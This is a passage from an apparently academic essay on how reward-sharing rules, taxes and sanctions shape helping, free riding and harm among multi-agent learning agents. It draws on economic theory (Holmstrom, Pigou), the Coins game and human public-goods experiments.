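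Whether learning agents act can depend on what they compare their rewards with. In the group of four under equal division, an agent that compares its own rewards from acting and not acting learns to act. If agents instead copy whichever groupmate scored highest, a lone actor earns 0.5 while the others earn 1.5, so it stops acting and everyone then earns 0.

### The missing learning signal

Even an agent that learns only from its own rewards has trouble learning an act whose reward excludes the actor. A green mushroom gives its eater 0.4 immediately, so an agent can learn that green is worth eating when there is no red nearby. A blue mushroom gives its eater nothing. The agent receives 0.75 whenever another agent eats blue, but this reward doesn't depend on what the agent itself has just done, so it gives the agent no reason to eat blue. Where digesting blue freezes the eater, the agent may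 even learn to avoid it. Longer training wouldn't help, because eating blue never produces a reward for the eater.

Powers and Lehmann list three ways selection can favour a costly helpful act: the actor's own share of the benefit, the later responses of others, and relatedness. Leaving the actor out of the shared reward removes the first, but the other two have rough equivalents for a learning agent.

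Later returns can come from reciprocity. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for groupmates that failed to feed, and are more likely to receive blood when they fail themselves. Returns can also come from regrowth, if other agents later eat the new blue mushrooms. If the actor loses 1 to give others 6, at least a sixth of what it gives must come back for it to break even. But delay makes credit assignment harder, and early in training no agent has learned to return favours, so the first helpful acts go unrewarded. Strong altruism faces a similar problem in evolution, because the first carriers of the trait meet almost no others.

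In training, a signal that includes others' rewards plays the role that relatedness plays in evolution. Under reward exchange with s = 0.4, for example, eating blue immediately brings the eater 15% of each of the four 0.75 shares, or 0.45 in total, while eating red brings it only 0.4. A designer can set these percentages directly, whereas relatedness in an evolving population depends on who happens to meet whom. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) is consistent with this.

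 In that paper's public goods model, other-regarding preferences promoted cooperation more effectively than self-regarding ones when both were equally productive.

### Exclusion as a sign of concern for others

Because exclusion removes the actor's own share, a helpful act under this rule says more about the actor's motives. Under equal division in the group of four, the act pays for itself, so a selfish agent performs it too. So would a mildly spiteful one, with any weight on others above −1/9. Under exclusion only an agent with a weight above 1/6 acts, if it expects nothing in return. Santos and Szathmáry make a similar point about biology, where other-only traits are clearly altruistic but whole-group traits cause confusion because they may benefit everyone involved. (Biologists define altruism by its effects on fitness, whatever the organism's intentions.)

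In the mushroom game, a selfish agent with no red mushroom nearby still eats green for its own 0.4 but gains nothing from blue, so the number of blue mushrooms eaten is the better measure of concern for others. It is still imperfect, because an agent may eat blue by accident while exploring or because it expects other agents to reciprocate. The best test is therefore a single encounter between strangers. Even then, the act shows only that the agent's weight on others is above c/v. Giving up 1 so that others receive 6 implies a weight of at least 1/6, but giving up 1 so that they receive 100 implies only 1/100, and an agent that gives up nothing may be completely indifferent to others.

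## Why does equal division still leave free riding?

Equal division gives an actor a selfish reason to help, but often too weak a one, because the actor bears the full burden of its effort and gets only a fraction of what that effort produces. In the mushroom game, an agent makes a yes-or-no choice, so a large enough share can be sufficient incentive. In most work, people choose how hard to try, and equal division then gives them too little incentive even in a pair.

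Suppose each member of a team chooses an effort e, which adds e to the team's output and costs the member e²/2. At effort e, a small increase adds 1 per unit to output and costs e per unit, so the team's total surplus is largest when every member chooses an effort of 1. Each member then produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5.

If n members divide the output equally, each member receives only 1/n of every extra unit they produce, so a selfish member stops at effort e = 1/n.

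| Team size | Effort per member | Total output | Output at efficient effort | Net payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.095 |

Total output is 1 at every team size, because when a new member adds effort, the others together cut theirs by the same amount. If the reward goes to everyone but the actor, a member earns nothing from its own effort, so no one contributes and the team produces nothing.

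Concern for others increases effort under both rules. If each agent gives the others' rewards a weight w, its effort is (1 + w(n − 1))/n under equal division and w under exclusion. In a team of five with w = 0.5, effort is 0.6 under equal division and 0.5 under exclusion. Under both rules, it reaches 1 only when w = 1. The threshold weights for the mushrooms were much lower because the agent only had to prefer one act to another, whereas here it weighs every additional bit of effort.

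Individual reward would solve the problem in this example, since a member that kept its own product would choose an effort of 1. But it requires knowing who produced what, and in many teams only the joint result is visible.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Unequal shares don't help either. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proved that if effort is private and costly, and the members divide exactly what they produce, no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. (Moral hazard here is the temptation to slack when nobody can see it.) Border's notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), fill gaps in the proof and list its assumptions. Output rises with each member's effort, at a constant or falling rate. Members care only about their pay minus their cost of effort, and pay can depend only on total output. The rule may fine a member, as long as all the payments add up to the output.

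Efficiency requires each member to work until one more unit of effort costs as much as the output it adds. A selfish member compares that cost with the added pay instead. The two levels of effort coincide only if every member's pay rises by a full dollar for each extra dollar of output. In a team of five, total pay would then have to rise by five dollars when output rose by one.

This argument works only if pay changes smoothly with output. An obvious alternative is a rule with a jump, such as a heavy fine for falling just below a target, because it makes even a little slacking very expensive. The complete proof therefore has to cover such rules.

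In the example, a team of two has an efficient output of 2. If one member cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9, output falls to 1.9 and the member saves 0.095. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. Nobody can tell which member slacked, so the rule must cut the other's pay by at least 0.095 too, for a total of at least 0.19. But the two must receive all of the remaining 1.9, so their combined pay can fall by only 0.1. A bigger fine for one would go to the other, who would then profit from slacking.

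The theorem applies only to effort that members can adjust by small amounts, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a selfish agent in a pair may perform a helpful act for half the reward. It also assumes a single measure of output. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient rule that divides the output exactly generally exists for a team of n members if their total number of effort choices, divided by n − 1, is smaller than the number of output measures. This condition never holds with one measure, but with two it holds for any team of three or more whose members each make one effort choice. The second measure presumably helps because the pattern of a shortfall helps to show who caused it.

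Whether members free ride also depends on their attitudes to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, described a "massacre" contract under which, if output falls short, one member drawn at random receives everything and all the others pay fines. The payments still add up to the output, but members who dislike risk enough, or who can pay large enough fines, would rather work than face the lottery.

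### Breaking the budget

The simplest solution is to let the members sometimes receive less than the full output. Suppose each of five members receives 1 if output reaches 5, and nobody receives anything if it doesn't. A member that slacks saves at most 0.5 and loses 1, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Somebody outside the team has to keep the output when the team misses the target. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal (the owner or employer), and as a reason firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

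Rasmusen points out that under budget breaking, if output falls slightly short of the target, all the members would like to cancel the contract and share what there is. They can prevent this by promising the output to an outsider, but the outsider then gains if they fall short. In the example, an outsider who stood to collect almost 5 could easily bribe a member to slack. Besides efficient effort, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works, because if four members do nothing, the fifth would need an effort of 5, at a cost of 12.5, to earn a payment of 1.

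A manager may also be unwilling to punish a whole team. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a manager who blames people for a failure only if she can infer that they were really responsible. When the whole team is formally responsible, she can't work out who should have taken charge, so she blames nobody, and nobody works. Making one member formally responsible can restore effort, because that member then has a reason to get the others to help. This works only if the manager cannot blame anyone else.

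*Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* (Kirstein and Cooter, 2006) analyses a more direct scheme, in which an "anti-sharer" pays every member the full value of the output and collects a fixed fee from each in return. An outsider in this role can bring about efficient effort. However, a member who takes the role supplies no effort, because it receives the output once and must pay the output's full value to each of the others.

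In the team of five, the other four would each choose an effort of 1, for a total surplus of 2, compared with 0.9 under equal division and 2.5 at full efficiency. In a pair, equal division is better, with a surplus of 0.75 against 0.5.

### Paying each agent for its contribution

Another approach is to find out what each member did. A supervisor can monitor effort, at a cost. Alternatively, a designer who can calculate what would have happened without an agent can pay it the difference. In multi-agent learning this payment is the difference reward, which *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) defines as

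D = G(z) − G(z without agent i's action),

where G is the group's total reward and z is the situation together with everyone's actions. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so whatever the agent does to raise its difference reward raises the group's total by the same amount. Economists call this the agent's marginal contribution. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) identifies it with the "wonderful life utility" of Wolpert and Tumer, an early form of the idea in multi-agent learning.

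The difference reward for eating a mushroom, compared with eating nothing, equals the total reward that mushroom gives the group, so a selfish agent trained on the difference reward would choose the blue mushroom.

Difference rewards don't always add up to what the group produced. Suppose two agents produce 1 only if both act. Removing either one would reduce the output to 0, so each gets a difference reward of 1 and the rewards total 2. If either agent could have produced the 1 alone, removing one of them when both act would change nothing, so the rewards total 0.

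The Shapley value gives each agent its average marginal contribution over every possible order in which the agents could join the group one at a time. In both of these cases, each agent gets 0.5. The payments always add up to exactly the total, and of the distribution rules that *Distributed control and game design* (2019) considers, only the Shapley value has this property.

But requiring the payments to add up to the team's reward weakens the incentive. Suppose the reward is 1 and both agents must act to earn it, at costs of 0.6 and 0.2. Together they would gain 0.2, but the first agent refuses because its Shapley payment is only 0.5. If one agent is enough and each has a cost of 0.2, the second still joins to collect 0.5, although it adds nothing. The difference reward gives the right incentive in both cases because it pays an agent 1 when its help is essential and 0 when it is unnecessary.

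Even paying for marginal contributions has limits when the budget is fixed and only the agents know their costs. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that pays contributors from such a budget, where each extra contributor adds less value the more there already are. The platform pays each contributor in proportion to its marginal contribution divided by the total value. This rule always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the best affordable group is worth at most about 2.1 times the group that takes part in any such equilibrium. The corresponding rule based on the Shapley value sometimes has no such equilibrium.

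### Why a simulator escapes the theorem

Rewards in a training run are numbers, so they don't have to come out of the agents' output. A simulator can credit each of five agents with the entire output, as in Kirstein and Cooter's scheme, but nobody has to fund the rewards. If each agent also bears the cost of its own effort, each chooses an effort of 1.

A common reward averages costs as well as output, so the averaging does no harm, as in the mushroom example. In the team of five, an agent gets a fifth of the output it adds but also bears only a fifth of the cost, so it still chooses an effort of 1. A human team can't pool costs so easily, because nobody else can see how much effort a member made, let alone take on a share of it.

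*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compares two rewards for each agent, the whole system's welfare and the agent's own marginal contribution, and finds that the worst equilibrium is equally good under both. This makes sense because the two rewards differ only by an amount the agent can't affect. But they differ in how easily agents learn from them. In a simulation described in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, where 168 agents decided when to visit a bar, the shared total was a noisy signal of what any one agent had done.

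Avoiding the theorem's conditions makes efficient effort an equilibrium, but agents may still not reach it. Suppose two agents produce a reward of 1 only if both act, and each agent's action subtracts 0.4 from the common reward. If both act, the common reward rises by 0.2. But an agent that acts alone lowers it by 0.4, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

### Team pay in the laboratory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several pay schemes on 408 students at New York University. In the equal-division scheme, students in groups of six each chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort. An effort of e cost the student e²/100, and the group earned 1.5 for each unit of total effort, plus or minus a random amount. Students saw only their own choice and the group's output. The efficient effort was 75, but a selfish student would choose a sixth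 of that, 12.5, whatever the others did, because each student received only a sixth of what their effort earned.

In the 33 groups that started with equal division, the students' average effort was 34.9 in the first round, well above the selfish prediction but less than half the efficient level. By the 25th round it had fallen to 18.6, most of the way down to the selfish prediction.

The experimenters compared equal division with individual pay under monitoring. Each student received 112.5, or 18.75 if an inspection found an effort below 75. The full wage equalled what each of six people would receive under equal division if all chose 75, so the difference between the two schemes was how pay depended on effort.

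When the chance of inspection was 70%, students earned 56.25 after costs by working and about 47 on average by doing nothing, and their median effort was 75. When the chance was 30%, doing nothing earned about 84. The median effort then fell almost to zero among students who had already experienced the 70% chance, though it sometimes rose above zero among those who started with the 30% chance. Only 30 students took part in the monitoring sessions, but their effort changed greatly with the chance of inspection. Individual pay worked when inspections were frequent but did worse than equal division when they were rare.

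Target schemes like Holmstrom's did poorly, although efficient effort was an equilibrium. Once a group had missed its target often enough, its output usually collapsed. Competition between two teams worked better. Each team divided its revenue equally, and the team that produced less paid 360 to the other. Efficient effort was also an equilibrium here, even though the two teams together received exactly what they produced. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the scheme uses two measures of output.

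Competition can also encourage sabotage, which this experiment excluded because students could only choose how much effort to make. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) considers a designer who doesn't know everything the agents could do. If a bonus goes to whoever produces more, each agent may find it easier to sabotage the other than to work, and if both do so they may produce nothing. The paper shows that, among rules that pay out exactly the value of the output, giving each member a fixed share offers the best guarantee against such surprises. Fixed shares can therefore be a sensible choice despite the free riding.

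The experiment also left out conversation and mutual supervision. Colleagues who share a reward have a reason to watch one another, and they can often see more than a manager. Nalbantian and Schotter note that most field studies find that group pay increases productivity, though many of those studies do not control for other explanations.

### When higher capacity increases free riding

Vacus and Korman (2023) show in *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* that making everyone more productive can reduce both output and payoffs in a team where some members free ride. In their company model, a worker either makes an effort and produces something of high quality, or saves the effort and produces something worse. Each worker's salary is a weighted average of their own product and their colleagues' products, with equal division as one case. The value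 of a salary to the worker levels off as the salary rises.

A simplified version with two workers shows how this happens. They share their output equally, and a salary above 1 is worth no more than a salary of 1. Making an effort lowers a worker's payoff by 0.2, and a worker who makes no effort produces half as much.

- If effort produces 1, a worker gains 0.25 by making it, whatever the other does. Both work, each has a payoff of 0.8, and total output is 2.
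- If effort produces 1.2, a worker whose colleague works already has a salary worth 0.9. Its own effort would add only 0.1, so it prefers to slack. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each works half the time. The average payoff falls to 0.75 and average output to 1.8.

A 20% rise in capacity has lowered output by 10%. Vacus and Korman prove that, for two workers, payoffs can fall as capacity rises under any salary rule that gives some weight to the colleague's product. In their simulations with four workers, total production also falls over part of the range. The paradox depends on each extra dollar of salary being worth less than the last. If every dollar is worth the same, higher capacity only makes effort more attractive, and the paradox does not occur.

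*Reward inequity can promote both public goods production and free riding* (Padget, Radford and Higginson, 2026) finds a related effect when animals receive a private reward for helping, as dwarf mongooses do when groupmates groom them after guard duty. The model also assumes that each extra unit of reward is worth less than the last. More generous rewards increase helping up to a point and then reduce it. When the rewards go disproportionately to the biggest contributors, some animals contribute more and others free ride.

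Excluding the actor from the shared part of the reward can remove the paradox. In Vacus and Korman's second model, animals look for fruit themselves or scrounge from others. A finder eats part of what it picks and shares the fruit that falls to the ground equally with all the scroungers. When there is more low-hanging fruit, which scroungers can also pick, everyone may end up with less to eat. This can't happen if only the scroungers eat the fallen fruit, because a finder's intake no longer depends on how many scroungers there are.

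## When would an agent do something that harms everyone?

A free rider fails to produce a benefit, but an agent can also act in ways that make others, and sometimes itself, worse off. In economics, an externality is an effect of one party's activity on another that market transactions don't reflect. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition to learning agents, for which an externality is an effect on others that the agent's own reward doesn't reflect. Green and blue mushrooms have positive externalities, orange ones have a negative one, and red ones have none.

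### The range of temptation

An agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.2 and gains nothing, so a selfish agent has no reason to eat one. A selfish agent is tempted to harm everyone, itself included, only if the act also brings it a private gain, as when a factory owner profits from a factory whose smoke drifts over the owner's house along with everyone else's. Let g now stand for that private gain, and h again for the loss to each of the n agents.

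- A selfish agent acts if g > h.
- The group loses if g < nh.

The act is therefore tempting and bad for the group when g is between h and nh. With h = 0.2 and five agents, this range is 0.2 to 1. For example, an agent that gains 0.5 comes out 0.3 ahead, while the other four lose 0.8 between them.

If the act spares the actor, a selfish agent acts for any gain, however small, and the group loses if g < (n − 1)h. The agent therefore harms the group when g is between 0 and 0.8, a range as wide as before but starting lower.

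Concern for others narrows both ranges. For a gain of 0.5, an agent refrains from a harm it shares if its weight on others is above 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the harm spares the agent, the weight must be above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for it to refrain.

Group size matters here much as it does under equal division. In a large group, the actor's own share of the harm is too small to deter it much. If a total harm of 1 falls equally on everyone, the tempting range is 0.5 to 1 with two agents, 0.2 to 1 with five and 0.01 to 1 with a hundred.

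Eating an orange mushroom may benefit the agent indirectly. In the version by Guo and colleagues, eating a mushroom of any colour makes a red one regrow with probability 0.25. If this means one new red mushroom, it is worth 0.25 on average to whoever gets it, slightly more than the 0.2 the agent loses by eating the orange one. A selfish agent with nothing else to eat might therefore eat an orange mushroom, but only if it had more than an 80% chance of reaching the new red one first. If all five agents had an equal chance, it would expect to get only 0.05 from the new mushroom.

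The same condition appears in biology. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (Dos Santos, Ghoul and West, 2018) considers a trait that harms every member of a group, including its bearer, such as an antibiotic made by bacteria that are not resistant to it. Selection can favour the trait if the same gene also provides a private benefit greater than the sum of the trait's cost, the harm to the bearer and the harm to its relatives. If the bacteria are unrelated, there is no harm to relatives and the condition becomes g > h, where g is the private benefit minus the trait's cost and h is the harm to the bearer.

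This result depends on the link between the benefit and the harm. When dos Santos and colleagues let mutations break a similar link between a private benefit and a cooperative trait, cheats that kept only the benefit took over wherever kin selection didn't favour cooperation. The same reasoning suggests that a harmful trait would disappear, since a mutant without it would avoid both its cost and its damage. A selfish agent has no reason to cause a shared harm if it can get the private gain another way.

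### Agents that want to be ahead

Some agents may care more about their rank than how much they earn. Suppose an agent wants to beat the average earnings of the others by as much as possible. It values an act at a − b, its own return minus the return to each other agent. This is equivalent to a negative weight on others, w = −1/(n − 1), or −0.25 in a group of five.

| Act | Own return | Return to each other agent | Value to a competitive agent |
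|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Orange | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Orange, if it spared the eater | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A competitive agent is indifferent to the orange mushroom, because eating one doesn't put it behind any other agent. It would sacrifice up to 0.2 reward to harm the others without harming itself. It would cause a shared harm for any private gain, however small, so the range of temptation for shared harm grows from 0.2–1 to 0–1.

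An agent eats orange for its own sake only if it is more hostile still, with a weight below −0.25. The general limit is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 in a pair but only about −0.01 in a group of a hundred. Slight spite is enough in a large group because one act hurts so many others.

Guo and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence about competitive agents. One of their training methods gives each agent a preferred ratio of the others' reward to its own, expressed as an angle. They tested angles from 0° (individualistic) to 90° (altruistic), but a competitive agent would need a negative angle. Competition can also arise unintentionally if agents copy whichever groupmate scored highest, because an act that lowers everyone else's score can then spread even if it earns the actor nothing.

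### Coins

Researchers have studied harm that spares the actor mainly in Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, each with its own colour, move around a 5-by-5 board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 for any coin it collects. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

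Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents under each of two reward schemes. Agents trained on their own rewards learned to grab every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards collected only coins of their own colour. In test games, the selfish agents scored an average of 2 each and the cooperative agents 68.

The selfish score is close to zero because, if players ignore colour, half the coins they take belong to the other player. Each coin then adds 1 to the pair's total and, on average, subtracts 1 from it.

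The tournament results also imply that a selfish agent paired with a cooperative one scored about 109, while its partner scored about −56. The temptation to be selfish is therefore strong, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent scores highest by exploiting a cooperator (109), followed by mutual cooperation (68), mutual selfishness (2) and being exploited (−56).

The pair also tried a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. Selfish agents competed for points and averaged −7. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards gently hit the ball back and forth and averaged −1.

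An agent will stop taking the other player's coins if it gives that player's reward enough weight relative to its own. If nobody else would collect the coin, the agent gains 1 by taking it and the owner loses 2, so the threshold weight is 1/2. If the owner would otherwise collect it, the owner also misses out on the 1 from collecting it. The owner then loses 3 in total, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

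Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They trained agents under reward exchange at five exchange ratios, where the ratio is the weight on the other agent's reward. The middle columns below show what an agent receives after the exchange if it takes the other player's coin and if it leaves the coin for its owner.

| Exchange ratio | Taking the coin | Leaving it for its owner | Total return in training |
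|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 162 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 163 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 164 |

The return nearly reaches its maximum at a ratio of 0.5. This fits a threshold of 1/3 better than one of 1/2, because agents would have been indifferent at 0.5 if the threshold were 1/2. But no ratio between 0.25 and 0.5 was tested, so the result doesn't locate the threshold precisely.

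The rise from 39 to 93 at a ratio of 0.25 is more surprising, because an agent below the threshold should still take every coin it can. A likely explanation is that collecting coins takes time. At this ratio, taking the other player's coin is worth only 0.2 more to an agent than leaving it, while taking its own is worth at least 0.8, so it has good reason to go for its own coins first.

Pairs trained on individual reward collected about 101 coins of their own colour, compared with 164 under common reward. Given their return of 39, they must also have taken about 62 coins from each other, for a total of about 163. They were just as good at collecting coins, but each coin an agent took from its partner lost the pair 1, when it would have gained them 1 if its owner had collected it.

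Even selfish agents took more of their own colour than chance would predict. This makes sense because a player that collects its own coin earns 1 point and prevents a possible loss of 2. Given the choice, a competitive player would take the other player's coin instead, because that puts it 3 points ahead rather than 1.

Coins is still a standard test. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a tournament between methods that try to influence how an opponent learns.

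### Taxing the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. Under a Pigouvian tax, an agent that causes a shared harm pays (n − 1)h, the combined loss of the other agents. It already bears its own loss of h, so it acts only if its gain g exceeds nh, which is exactly when the group gains. With five agents and h = 0.2, the tax is 0.8. In Coins, a tax of 2 would turn the gain of 1 from taking the other player's coin into a loss of 1.

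The effect of the tax depends on who receives it. If all five agents split it equally, the actor gets 0.16 back and will still act for any gain above 0.84, even though the group loses unless the gain is above 1. If only the other four agents receive it, the actor faces the full tax. Excluding the actor from a share therefore strengthens its incentive not to harm here, although it weakens the incentive to help.

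A tax can also fix problems that better learning can't. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes agents choosing routes through a network, where independent choices can make the total travel time 4/3 of what a central planner would achieve. The agents are already learning correctly from their rewards, so closing the gap takes a toll that changes those rewards.

A subsidy for avoiding harm works similarly. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent that can move quickly and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that cleans up pollution. Without a subsidy, the agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly. A simple subsidy led it to take the detour more often early in each episode, so less pollution built up.

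In a complicated environment, a designer may not know how much harm each action does. Hua and colleagues' method, Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax (LOPT), has another program, the tax planner, learn the tax. The planner observes the whole environment and everyone's actions. At each step it takes a percentage of each agent's reward and decides how to divide the proceeds. Its reward is the total reward of all the agents, and it is penalized if taxes and payments don't balance. The other agents learn from their rewards after tax.

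The paper's formula for the ideal tax differs from Pigou's. It measures an externality by how far the group's total falls below the best possible total, so it subtracts the actor's gain from the harm. If an act gives the actor a private gain of 0.9 and costs each of five agents 0.2, the group's total falls by only 0.1, but the other four agents lose 0.8 in total. A tax of 0.1 would not deter the actor. The trained planner searches for whatever rates raise the total, so it isn't bound by this formula.

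Hua and colleagues first tested LOPT in Escape Room, where one agent gets a reward of 10 for opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever and lose 1 each. Agents that learned from their own rewards failed completely because none would pull the lever. LOPT quickly reached the best possible total with two agents (one needed at the lever) and with three (two needed). Its planner taxed the agent that opened the door and rewarded those that pulled the lever. A rival method, in which agents learn to reward one another, came close to the best total but was less stable.

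In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if some agent removes waste from the water, and cleaning earns nothing. LOPT came close to the best total reward with two agents and did better than three other methods with five. In one five-agent episode, two agents only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, one only cleaned and received large payments, and the other two did both.

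These tests mostly involve rewarding agents for help they would otherwise withhold, so they provide less evidence about deterring active harm. The planner also needs to see everything, which would be difficult in a large or decentralised system. Hua and colleagues list a decentralised version as future work.

### Harm as a sanction

An agent may also harm others, and lose some reward itself, to change what they do later. The private gain g then comes from their future cooperation. In the original Melting Pot environment, agents can use the orange mushroom to punish others, and in Commons Harvest they can zap others to protect apples from overharvesting.

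Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent for Coins that uses sanctions of this kind. It has learned both a cooperative and a selfish policy, and starts with the cooperative one. Whenever its partner departs from cooperation, the agent estimates how much the partner gained. Once the total exceeds a set limit, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

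Two such agents scored 63 each, almost as much as two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish partner, the agent scored 16 less than it would have by being selfish too, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less. The agent's partner earned 33 more by cooperating than by being selfish. A new selfish learner paired with the agent learned to cooperate, whereas one paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

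The sanction has to be proportionate and temporary. An agent that played grim trigger scored only 2 when paired with a copy of itself, because it mistook harmless differences in its partner's movements for defections.

Agents can also sanction each other through the rewards they learn from, without a central planner. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) have each agent report its reward to its neighbours when it did at least as well as it expected. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported reward. If a defector repeatedly earns 0 while its partner earns −3, the difference is −3. The method adds this difference to the defector's reward and subtracts it from the partner's, so the two swap payoffs and the defector no longer gains by defecting.

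In two-player Coins, agents trained this way tied with a fixed-payment method for the highest rate of collecting their own colour. With four players, they did slightly better than that method. Indiscriminate collecting does more harm in the four-player game, because three quarters of the coins belong to somebody else and the group loses 0.5 per coin on average. When Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of the rewards during training, cooperation deteriorated under fixed payments but largely persisted under their own method. Their method relies on agents replying truthfully, because a false reply can penalise an innocent agent.

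Dos Santos and colleagues recall an argument from research on humans that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, cooperative or harmful. Whether a sanction helps the group depends on what the agents punish.

### Projects that hurt outsiders

Cooperation within a group can itself harm people outside it. For example, a dam may benefit the people who decide to build it but damage farms downstream. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, tested how 236 subjects at Georgia State University behaved in this kind of situation.

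Subjects played eight rounds in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round. A token was worth 2 cents if kept. If contributed, it paid 1 cent to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 1 cent and the group as a whole gained 2. In some treatments, each contributed token also took 3 cents from each of two outsiders, who had no say, for a total loss of 6 cents.

A selfish person keeps every token. A person who cares equally about everyone also keeps every token, because outsiders lose more from a contribution than the other members gain. Contributing makes sense mainly for someone who cares about the group but much less about the outsiders, or who expects other members to return the favour.

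| Treatment | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No outsiders | 47.3% |
| Outsiders from other groups in the same room | 24.9% |
| Outsiders in a separate room | 43.4% |

Contributions fell by about half when the outsiders were in the same room. When the outsiders were in a separate room, contributions fell only slightly and the change was not statistically significant, though only ten groups played that version. The outsiders lost the same amount either way, so the subjects' restraint seems to have depended on contact with the people they harmed. Subjects in the same room may also have held back because they could turn out to be outsiders to another group.

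Pooling rewards within a group would make this problem worse. If a designer trained the four members on their common reward and ignored the outsiders' losses, each member would gain from every contribution. They would learn to contribute all their tokens, costing the outsiders 6 cents for every 2 cents the group gained.

In a second version, the members took turns as the "Stakeholder", who received 3 cents from each contributed token instead of 1. By contributing a token, the Stakeholder gained 1 cent but everyone together, including outsiders, lost 2 cents, so the act fell within the range of temptation. Stakeholders contributed 93% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 83% when outsiders were in the same room and 85% when outsiders were elsewhere. The other members contributed about a third of theirs in all three cases, and the outsiders' presence made no significant difference.

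Part of the reason was that members traded favours. They gave more to a Stakeholder who had been generous to them when they were the Stakeholder. Giving a token initially cost a member 1 cent and brought back about 0.9 tokens on average, worth 2.7 cents to a Stakeholder. The outsiders had no favours to offer in return.

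## How do people and language models respond to their own share and the others' share?

If people weigh their own loss against the others' gain, as the threshold weight assumes, they should contribute more when their own return rises, and also when only the return to others rises.

In a 1992 working paper, Carter, Drainville and Poulin tested every combination of a high or low return to the contributor and a high or low return to the others, in groups of four. Raising either return increased contributions, and the contributor's own return had the larger effect. But they ran only one session of 20 people for each combination, and participants saw one another's decisions during the session, so their choices may not have been independent. Goeree and colleagues built on this design and removed the feedback.

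### Ten decisions without feedback

The 32 subjects, students in South Carolina and Virginia, each filled in a sheet with ten decisions. For each decision they had 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each if kept. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. A ten-sided die then determined which decision counted. Subjects did not learn what others had chosen while they were making their decisions, so they could not return a favour or retaliate. A selfish person would therefore contribute nothing in any of the ten decisions.

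The table lists the decisions in order of their threshold weight.

| Group size | Own return (cents) | Return to each other member (cents) | Threshold weight | Mean contribution (of 25 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.06 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.08 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 12.4 |
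| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.9 |

In groups of four, with the return to each other member held at 2 cents, raising the contributor's own return from 2 to 4 cents increased the mean contribution from 4.9 to 10.7 tokens. Raising the return to each other member from 2 to 6 cents, with the contributor's own return held at 2 cents, increased the mean contribution almost as much, from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens. The first change gave the contributor 2 extra cents, while the second gave the other three members 12 extra cents in total (4 each). On this comparison, a cent for oneself counted about as much as six cents for other people.

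The usual design gives the contributor and the others equal returns, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Raising both returns from 2 to 4 cents lifted contributions from 4.9 to 10.6, but raising only the contributor's own return had the same effect. Once the contributor's return was 4 cents, contributions in groups of four didn't increase until the return to others reached 6 cents.

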